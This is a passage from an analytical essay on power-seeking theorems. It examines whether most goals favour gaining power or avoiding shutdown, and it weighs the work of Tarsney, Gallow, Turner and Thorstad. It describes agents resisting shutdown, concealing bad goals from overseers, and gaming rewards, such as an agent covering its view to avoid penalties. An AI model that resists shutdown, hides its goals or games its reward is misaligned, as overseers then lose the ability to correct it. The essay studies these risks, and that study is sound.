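We can quantify that risk. We scale the utilities so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1. Suppose the stronger position lets the agent move 5 percentage points more probability from its worst outcome to its best than the best lottery in the weaker position does. If the weaker position is worth v, the stronger one is worth at least v + 0.05. A gamble that leads to the stronger position but ends in the worst outcome with probability p is worth at least (1 − p)(v + 0.05). Since v + 0.05 is at most 1, this is more than v whenever p is below 0.05. So an agent with any non-uniform goal does better by taking any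 such risk below 5%, whatever the distribution over goals.

All this assumes that the agent doesn't mind how it gets power. Tarsney accepts that an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. He suspects the weaker results would still hold, because someone who doesn't know the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. Gaining power in his sense also need not leave anyone else with less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each defer to any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings.

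### Positions that power cannot rank

These relations leave many positions unranked. Tarsney writes that real choices rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most actions close off some possibilities while keeping others open. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions, such as one given by a single score for power, can be even weakly convergent.

His proof compares two kinds of control over three outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. The second lets it choose one outcome to receive probability 3/5, while the others get 1/5 each. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first kind, because ruling out the terrible outcome gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that finds only one outcome acceptable prefers the second, which gives it that outcome with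 probability 3/5 instead of 1/2.

Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0, the middle one m and the best one 1. Ruling out the worst has expected utility (1 + m)/2, and promoting the best has expected utility (3 + m)/5. The first is larger when m is above 1/3, so the result depends on how often that holds.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Probability that ruling one out is better |
|---|---|
| Two at 1 and one at 0 | 1 |
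| IID uniform | 0.67 |
| Tenth powers of IID uniform draws | 0.18 |
| One at 1 and two at 0 | 0 |

All four distributions are symmetric. The first and last aren't regular, but regular distributions can come as close to them as we like.

Tarsney considers scoring a position by the highest probability that the agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, so there are eight events here. The first position scores 0.69 and the second 0.65, yet agents that are hard to please choose the second. With infinitely many outcomes there are uncountably many events, so the score itself would need a measure over events.

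### Absolute and near-absolute power

An agent has *absolute power* if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for the agent, whatever its utility function. Tarsney adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries.

Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome with probability at least 0.95. If utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, this position is worth at least 0.95 under every goal that values some outcomes more than others, so the agent prefers it to any alternative worth less than 0.95. The exceptions are agents that already expect to do very well. For example, an agent that most wants to be off, and can switch itself off for certain, gets a utility of 1 without any further power.

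Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless their other prospects are already good or seeking that power has very large downsides. It may predict little in a world where many agents hold power and none can hope to dominate. His theorems don't establish which kind of world future machines will face.

### Infinitely many options

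Now suppose the outcomes form an infinite list A₁, A₂, A₃, …. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the value of a position is the least upper bound of the expected utilities of the lotteries it offers.

Inclusion is still weakly convergent, because the two-line proof doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, but it is no longer strictly convergent. Suppose the weaker position offers A₂, A₃, …, and the stronger one adds A₁. If utilities are IID uniform on [0, 1], the least upper bound without A₁ is 1 with probability 1. Adding A₁ doesn't raise it, so the two positions have the same value.

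The strict result returns if the weaker position has finitely many strategies, for example if shutdown leads to a single lottery. This requires a new version of regularity, since the original refers to volume. Replacing volume with the infinite product of uniform distributions would be too demanding. Under uniform draws, the average utility of the first n outcomes tends to 1/2. If we square every draw, the average tends to 1/3, so the utility functions whose average tends to 1/2 have probability zero. The squared draws would then fail to be regular, although they give positive probability to every range of utilities for any finite set of outcomes. Since symmetry over an infinite list allows only mixtures of IID draws, only mixtures that give the uniform distribution positive weight would be regular, though Tarsney wanted to avoid assuming uniform utilities.

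A better replacement is *full support*, which requires every nonempty open set of utility functions to have positive probability. The proofs for inclusion and permuted interiority use only open sets, so nothing is lost in the finite case. With infinitely many outcomes, we again have to decide which utility functions are close to one another:

- If close functions must nearly agree on every outcome at once, no distribution has full support. For each set of outcomes, take the function that gives 1 to its members and 0 to everything else. The balls of radius 1/4 around these functions don't overlap, and there are uncountably many of them, but only countably many can have positive probability.
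- If close functions need only nearly agree on some long finite list of outcomes, IID uniform draws and their squares both have full support. This is enough when the weaker position has finitely many strategies, because in any given lottery the outcomes far down the list have too little probability to matter much.

A continuum of positions can be easier to handle than an infinite list of them. For continuous utility functions on a closed corridor, many Gaussian processes have full support even in the first sense, once we squash their values into the range from 0 to 1. A robot with a utility function drawn this way is strictly more likely to choose a position that lets it stop anywhere in 1000 centimetres than one that limits it to the first 999. The distribution over its goals can't be symmetric under every permutation of points, because most permutations destroy continuity, but the argument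 from inclusion doesn't use symmetry.

### Interiors that turn out to be empty

Interiority never holds on an infinite list of outcomes, because no set of lotteries has an interior. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so for any positive amount, some outcome has a smaller probability. In the lottery 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the ninth outcome has a probability of about 0.002. If we move 0.003 from it to the first outcome, every entry stays within 0.003 of its old value, but the ninth becomes negative, so the list is no longer a lottery. We can do the same with every lottery and every positive distance. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change this, so permuted interiority never holds either.

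Measuring nearness differently doesn't solve the problem. *Regularity conditions via generalized interiority notions in convex optimization* (Boţ and Csetnek, 2009) considers the set of infinite lists of nonnegative numbers whose p-th powers have a finite sum, for any p of at least 1. The interior of this set is empty. So is its *algebraic* interior, which consists of the points from which we can move some distance in every direction without leaving the set, even if that distance depends on the direction. For example, suppose we start from the lottery 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, lower the k-th entry in proportion to 1/2^(k/2), and add the total to the first entry. However small the step, some entry far down the list becomes negative.

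Jonathan Borwein and Adrian Lewis introduced a possible substitute, the *quasi-relative interior*. A point belongs to it if, for every direction that leads from the point into the set, there are directions arbitrarily close to the opposite one that also lead into the set. In the example from Boţ and Csetnek, it contains exactly the lists whose entries are all positive. For the set of all lotteries, it contains exactly those that give every outcome a positive probability. Such a lottery is never the best for a non-uniform goal, because it gives some probability to a worse outcome.

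That settles the comparison with a single lottery, but the strict preference can still fail when the weaker position offers infinitely many. Suppose the agent there can give any chosen outcome a probability as close to 1 as it likes, provided that every outcome keeps some chance. The values of the available lotteries then approach the value of absolute power. Two further conditions restore a strict preference. In the weaker position, each outcome must have a positive minimum probability that holds for every strategy, though this minimum may differ between outcomes. In the stronger position, the agent must be able to take any of the weaker position's lotteries and replace it, with probability δ, by an outcome of its choice.

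Let S be the least upper bound of the utilities and v the value of the weaker position. Under the first condition, v is less than S for every non-uniform goal. Under the second, the stronger position is worth at least v + δ(S − v), which is more than v.

On a continuum, even the quasi-relative interior can be empty. Boţ and Csetnek give the example of functions that assign a separate nonnegative number to each real number, where the p-th powers of the assigned numbers have a finite sum. Only countably many of the assigned numbers can be positive, so none of these functions is positive everywhere. Densities avoid this problem. *A Note on Cores and Quasi Relative Interiors in Partially Finite Convex Programming* (Lindstrom, 2020) cites a result from Borwein and Lewis that the quasi-relative interior of a standard space of nonnegative functions contains those that are positive *almost everywhere*,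 meaning everywhere except on a set of measure zero.

We are therefore using a measure again, but only to determine which sets are negligible. The same sets of positive speeds have length zero whether we use speed, its logarithm, kinetic energy or time per metre as the coordinate, so we no longer have to choose between them. However, we have to ignore goals that concern only a negligible set, so a robot that cares only about stopping at exactly 500 centimetres counts as indifferent.

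### Two positions that each have more power

Permuted inclusion fails in a different way, by ranking two positions as each strictly more powerful than the other. This happens when one position offers every on state and the other offers every off state, because both sets are infinite and each contains a copy of the other with states left over.

This can't happen with finitely many outcomes. If one permutation sent the first set into a proper part of the second, and another sent the second into a proper part of the first, then applying both in turn would send the first set into a proper part of itself. Repeating this combined permutation would keep the set inside that proper part, but repeating any permutation of finitely many outcomes eventually returns every outcome to its original place. The same argument applies to an infinite list if each permutation may move only finitely many outcomes.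 Under that restriction, the on and off positions are unranked.

Finite trees also prevent the problem, even if their chance events have infinitely many outcomes. A finite tree has finitely many strategies, so the lotteries available from these strategies and their mixtures form a compact set. Permuting outcomes preserves the distances between lotteries, and a compact set cannot be mapped onto a proper subset of itself with all distances preserved. A strict tie in both directions therefore needs infinitely many options as well as infinitely many outcomes.

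### Near-absolute power over an infinite list

Absolute power remains at least as good as any other position when there are infinitely many outcomes. Near-absolute power loses some of its advantage, because much narrower control may be enough. For example, suppose utilities are IID uniform. One agent can bring about any even-numbered outcome with certainty. Another can bring about any outcome with probability 0.99, but otherwise gets one fixed outcome.

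| Outcomes | Certain control over half of them | 99% control over all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| infinitely many | 1 | 0.995 |

The table gives the average value of each position. With 10 or 100 outcomes, the wider but less reliable power is better on average. With an infinite list of outcomes, guaranteed control over half of them is better with probability 1.

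In a continuous space, near-absolute power also depends on how precise the goals are. A robot whose position has a normally distributed error of 1 centimetre stops at any exact point with probability zero, so by the strict definition it has no power over exact positions. It can still achieve close to its maximum utility if its utility function hardly changes over several centimetres. But if its utility is 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere, its expected utility is 0 whatever it does.

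## Which distribution over goals is the right one

Few real choices satisfy inclusion. When a choice doesn't, the probability that shutdown is optimal depends on how likely each goal is, so anyone who states that probability has to defend a distribution over goals. Researchers and their critics have argued for particular distributions by appealing to ignorance, to the independence of an agent's desires, to the way the agent represents its environment, and to training.

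### Equal chances from ignorance

Under the principle of indifference, all ways of rearranging rewards among states are equally likely, so the finite theorem's count becomes a probability. Tarsney's symmetry condition on utility functions has a similar motivation.

Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the principle of indifference can give several answers to one question. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. We can therefore ask the same question about a robot whose goal is to stop at a particular point in a round room, if stopping within half a radius of the centre switches it off.

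| Random chord | Robot's random target | Probability of a long chord, or of a target in the shutdown zone |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | Halfway between two random points on the wall | 1/3 |
| Pick a direction from the centre, then a distance | The same | 1/2 |
| Pick a midpoint anywhere in the disc | Anywhere on the floor | 1/4 |

Every choice in the table is uniform. As with the scales for a robot's speed, the environment is the same in each row.

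The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question has one answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if we move or enlarge the circle slightly. Only the second method meets this requirement, and Jaynes reported that the results of throwing straws at a circle on the floor agreed with it. Thrown straws have the symmetry he relied on. To defend equal weights for goals in a similar way, one would have to show that design and training treat all final states alike.

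The same difficulty arises in finite environments, because splitting or merging states changes how many there are. The principle of indifference gives shutdown a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "shutdown" and "something else", but 1/4 if "something else" is split into A, B and C.

Equal probabilities also describe an observer's ignorance, which is different from how goals vary between machines. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 agents, each with one favourite among four final states, and an observer gives each agent a probability of 1/4 of favouring shutdown. That probability is consistent with the factory choosing each agent's favourite independently or choosing one favourite for all of them. The chance that no agent favours shutdown is about 10⁻¹²⁵ in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

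Some readers of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* rejected the idea of counting goals altogether. One commenter called the notions of "most goals" and a "randomly selected goal" "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst", and compared some arguments for AI doom to a misuse of the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all learning methods predict equally well on average across every possible rule they might have to learn.

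Suppose a program has to learn a rule that answers yes or no for each combination of ten binary inputs. There are 1,024 combinations, and the program is given the correct answers for 1,000 of them. The other 24 can have any answers, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 rules fit the answers it was given, and only one of these rules is entirely correct. If we treated these rules as equally likely, we would expect the program to do no better than guessing on the other 24 combinations. Real programs often do much better, because the rules people want them to learn have structure and the programs tend to learn rules with that kind of structure.

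Counting still gives the right odds when an unseen answer has nothing to do with the seen ones, because the program can then only guess. A counting argument about goals therefore needs a reason to think that whatever produces the goals likewise doesn't favor some over others.

### Independent desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw, and asks which choices would then be more likely. Desires assign a number to each *world*, a complete way things could turn out. Gallow calls them randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

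- Every world has the same expected desirability.
- A world is as likely to exceed this average by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how desirable some worlds are gives no information about the others.

The appendix adds a continuity condition, which rules out ties. Unlike the IID assumption, these assumptions allow some worlds to vary more in desirability than others and exclude lopsided distributions such as the exponential.

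Gallow proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. If shutdown has only one alternative, and no further choices follow, the agent is as likely to prefer shutdown as the alternative, whatever resources the alternative brings.

With three or more acts, the odds can differ. Suppose desires are also IID and normal, with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to various worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility has standard deviation

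σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if its result is certain, 0.71σ if it is a toss-up between two worlds, and 0.1σ if it is an even gamble among 100. An act whose expected utility varies more is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If an agent must choose among these three acts, and no world can result from more than one of them, the probability of being best is 0.40 for the first, 0.35 for the second and 0.25 for the third. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less up to chance.

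Gallow also shows that each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, provided that no world can result from two different acts. Whether this condition holds depends on what counts as a world. Gallow satisfies it by including in each world a record of what the agent did, and notes that many formal treatments, including Turner and colleagues', leave the record out. Without the record, an agent that could bring about any world with certainty would never gain by gambling.

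Another bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one per day, and must take the fifth if it has turned down the other four. Under IID desires each prize is equally likely to be the favourite, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Gallow considers an agent that can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that is sure to make it choose a. Keeping them leaves two possible worlds to choose from and changing them leaves one, so with IID desires the agent keeps them with probability 2/3.

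A bias towards choices that leave more choices for later can favour risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most plans begin with playing, so an agent that picks a plan at the outset will probably play. From results like these, Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that machine superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

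Gallow assumes finitely many worlds throughout, which guarantees that some are most desired. The odds between two acts are still even with countably many worlds if the variances of desires share an upper bound, because the difference between the two expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative. The biases need more care. If the game with prizes never ends and desires are IID normal, then with probability 1 there is no best prize. On a continuum, the third condition brings back the problem of giving every point an independent reward.

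### The forum's objections to independence

One commenter on Gallow's draft pointed out that even odds between any two complete plans imply little about first steps. For example, suppose one plan shuts the agent down at once and 999 plans keep it on. Shutdown can have even odds against each of the 999 and still be the best plan in only one of a thousand draws. Gallow had earlier told the same commenter that there are two opposing biases when an agent can gain power, because gaining power often leads to more plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance.

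Another commenter objected to the third condition, arguing that people should expect "similar" worlds to have similar values. A reader who agreed suggested that a Gaussian process with correlated values would be more realistic.

The table compares the size of these effects by giving the probability that shutdown is the best plan. We assume that shutdown leads to one world for certain, every world's desirability has a standard normal distribution, and no two plans can lead to the same world. In the last column, the desirabilities of the worlds in which the agent stays on have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and none with that of the shutdown world.

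| Plans that keep the agent on | One unrelated world each | Even gamble among 100 unrelated worlds each | One similar world each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Either change removes most of the effect of having 999 plans. If the plans are gambles, each one's expected utility is close to average, so even the best is rarely outstanding. If they lead to similar worlds, they are good or bad together. Given any two plans, each is still equally likely to be the better one despite this correlation, because the Gaussian distribution is unchanged if we reverse every deviation from the average.

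Another reader doubted that the model matched reality. Gallow replied that the distribution was the most natural one that came to mind, that it was chosen to be charitable to the claim that most goals favour power, and that critics who disliked it should propose another. Gallow also appealed to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have any desires. But that thesis doesn't establish whether an agent that values one world highly is likely to value a nearly identical one. The request for an alternative is fair, and the Gaussian process is a reasonable answer, although someone has to choose its length scale.

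The first commenter also proposed a continuous test case in which a state consists of 1,000 real numbers and the agent acts for a million steps. Its utility function is drawn at random from a Gaussian process over whole histories. Early in the game, the agent can gain resources or technology that let it change the numbers more. The commenter thought most random goals would clearly favour gaining this control first. Gallow was not at all confident of that and called the question difficult. Judging by the table, the answer could depend on how predictable the extra control is and how quickly the utility function varies.

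One must choose an environment as well as a distribution over goals. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, and so proves some results for every decision and others only for particular decisions.

### The agent's own list of states

The verdict may depend on how we divide the world into states. Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's construction settles this division. An agent receives observations in one encoding, such as game screens or camera images, and sends actions in another. Once these encodings are fixed, the environment's dynamics determine the MDP, provided that the agent sees the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

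Turner's example is the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. A critic might say that death by the red ghost is really five googolplex states that look alike to us, so most goals favour dying. Turner replies that this is a false claim about the encoding. He accepts that if designers could write reward functions that distinguished all those states, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

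This rule would resolve several earlier ambiguities. A camera with 100 × 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce about 10²⁴⁰⁸² images. If each image is a state, the number of states is finite, and a continuum only approximates them. An encoding can also pick out a coordinate. One sensor might report a robot's speed in equal steps, while another reports the logarithm of its speed in equal steps. But some encodings still allow infinitely many states, as when an agent's state includes a transcript of unlimited length.

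Turner posted the argument on a forum as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, and one critic replied that it only moved the subjectivity to the choice of interface. Pac-Man could be modelled with just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Moving away from the ghost would then not count as power-seeking. The critic thought that designers would avoid such a crude model because it performs badly, and would avoid needlessly detailed ones because they are hard to use. Reasonable encodings might then lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking, though the critic saw no reason to expect a single correct encoding.

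Turner replied that predictions don't need a single encoding, because we can take the real environment, consider the encodings that designers might supply, choose a distribution over reward functions for each, and see what the theorems predict. He found it plausible that the encoding would rarely matter much in practice, but didn't claim this. The speed sensors are a possible counterexample. With IID rewards for each reading, the probability that the best cruising speed is in the earlier fast range falls from 10/11 to 1/2 when the second sensor replaces the first. The goals people give to robots seem unlikely to change so much with the sensor.

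A second critic, ofer, raised the problem of states that include a record of past actions. Suppose a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the blog is part of the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the states form a branching tree. If the student always has the same number of actions, all states have equal POWER under IID rewards. The critic's more practical example was a chatbot whose state might include the whole conversation, perhaps even messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window.

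Turner agreed that POWER is constant in such a model and concluded that most reward functions there don't favour any particular kind of message. The critic still expected a capable sales agent to seek control if its reward depended on payments, and suggested giving more weight to simple reward functions. They were partly discussing different distributions, since a distribution over arbitrary rewards for transcripts favours no branch, but a reward for money received favours some. An encoding determines which reward functions are possible, but Turner's procedure still requires someone to decide how likely each one is.

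### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland example is a problem for this decision because it changes the number of shutdown-like states without changing anything else. Suppose an agent can choose among 99 ordinary final states and one shutdown state, and rewards are IID and continuous. Shutdown is best with probability 1/100. Dreamland replaces the shutdown state with 900 harmless states. The agent can move between them or stay in any one of them, but it can't leave the set. For an agent that maximises average reward, the best state is then in Dreamland with probability 900/999, or about 90%.

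Thorstad uses the reversal to question whether the threat is durable, that is, whether it lacks an easy fix. Turner's appeal to the encoding doesn't avoid the reversal, because designers could build an agent that really observes 900 different states.

One could reply that an agent would value the states in Dreamland alike. To see how much this matters, suppose all rewards are standard normal, and that rewards in Dreamland are correlated while those of the 99 ordinary states remain independent.

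| Correlation within Dreamland | Probability that the best state is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

The original conclusion holds again as the correlation approaches 1. But this reply also depends on how similar the ordinary states are to one another. If they all share one reward and Dreamland's states all share another, each side has the higher reward half the time.

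Thorstad's second objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by permuting its values. His example is an agent that values shutdown at 3, the best state in one room at 2 and the best state in another room at 1. Swapping the values of shutdown and the first room's best state gives an agent that would enter that room, but the original agent still acts on its own values. Thorstad therefore calls facts about permuted values "motivationally inert". They would matter if the original agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values, but the theorem contains no model of how agents acquire values.

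Turner and colleagues concede part of this in their footnote on the counting measure, and they note that designers try to specify good reward functions. The disagreement is mainly about whether designers are likely to succeed, which the theorem doesn't address.

### What training selects

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the omission "designer neutrality". He argues that we want to know what will probably happen given the choices designers make, and that a theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgment. A commenter on Gallow's draft went further, saying that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one the actual training procedure produces.

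Researchers have examples of the goals that training produces, but these aren't enough to determine a distribution. Thorstad (2026) reviews several. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees quickly where there were many, then caused deforestation elsewhere. A third, which lost reward for each unwatered tomato it could see, put a bucket over its head, which blocked its view of the tomatoes.

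In these mistakes, the agent pursued something that had regularly accompanied success, which doesn't look like the result of a random permutation. If a game contained 50 kinds of object and training permuted their values at random, an agent would be as likely to collect floor tiles as keys. The examples therefore count against a symmetric distribution, at least for simple agents.

But they don't show that training favours shutdown. In many tasks, successful agents also tend to stay on, because an agent that switches itself off early gets no further reward. Designers who want a robot to deliver parcels will discard one that shuts itself down instead of delivering them. Training may therefore make immediate shutdown an even rarer goal than it is under IID rewards, for reasons unrelated to the number of alternatives. The robot's delivery record may contain no evidence, though, about whether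 it would accept an order to shut down.

A goal can also be useful without giving an agent reason to acquire a lot of power. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

Thorstad is optimistic about more capable systems because language models show considerable moral understanding. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a badly worded goal need not lead a model to endorse a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do over a long task with real tools, since a system can answer a question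 correctly and act differently later. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and places the burden of proof on those who expect the motivation to be badly deficient.

He also grants that current systems are hard to interpret and that an agent with bad goals may have reason to hide them. Researchers therefore can't simply inspect a large sample of trained systems and count how many have goals that favour shutdown.

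We can still ask how training would change a symmetric distribution. Suppose rewards for shutdown and 99 alternatives start out IID, and training then ensures that shutdown ranks above m of the alternatives. Shutdown is the best of all 100 with probability 1/100, and the best of the m + 1 tested outcomes with probability 1/(m + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that shutdown is best overall, once training has done its work:

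(m + 1)/100

Testing nine alternatives raises the probability from 1% to 10%, and testing 49 raises it to 50%. With infinitely many alternatives and uniform rewards, the probability stays at zero after any finite number of tests.

This pessimistic result relies on independence, which means that training on the tested outcomes doesn't affect the agent's rewards for the rest. Suppose instead that the alternatives, finite or infinite in number, fall into ten kinds, and that an agent gives the same reward to all outcomes of one kind. Ten tests, one for each kind, are then enough to make shutdown best overall. How well training generalises to untested outcomes can therefore matter more than how many of them there are.

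### How much bias would reverse the count

Defenders of the counting argument don't need exact symmetry. Suppose an agent has one favourite among 100 final states, and shutdown is k times as likely to be the favourite as each of the other 99. The probability that the agent favours shutdown is k/(k + 99).

| k | Probability that the agent favours shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.50 |
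| 1,000 | 0.91 |

The best reply to Thorstad is that the number of alternatives measures how strongly design and training must favour shutdown to outweigh them. On this view, the theorem is a starting point, and anyone who expects a different outcome should explain what would favour shutdown that strongly. Designers' good intentions aren't enough of an explanation, since even a tenfold advantage leaves shutdown with a probability of 9%.

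Critics can answer that learning regularly overcomes much larger ratios. The program answered all 24 unseen cases correctly, even though more than 16 million rules fitted its data. If training can overcome a ratio that large, 99 to 1 is a small obstacle, and a large number of bad outcomes is only weak evidence that an agent will want one of them.

The comparison is only as good as the training data, though. The program succeeded because the cases it had seen, together with its preference for structured rules, pointed to the right answers. Suppose one robot accepts shutdown orders because it wants to obey, and another accepts them only while its operators can enforce them. If training never includes a situation in which the two would behave differently, the data can't favour the first. Defenders can then say that the choice between such goals depends on the learner's biases, which may well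 be unknown. Even then, the relevant count is of goals that fit the training data, weighted by those biases, and the number of final states doesn't determine it.

If an agent has a single favourite outcome and there are infinitely many alternatives to shutdown, defenders can't start by giving every outcome the same positive probability of being the favourite, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. They have to estimate directly how likely the agent is to favour something other than shutdown.
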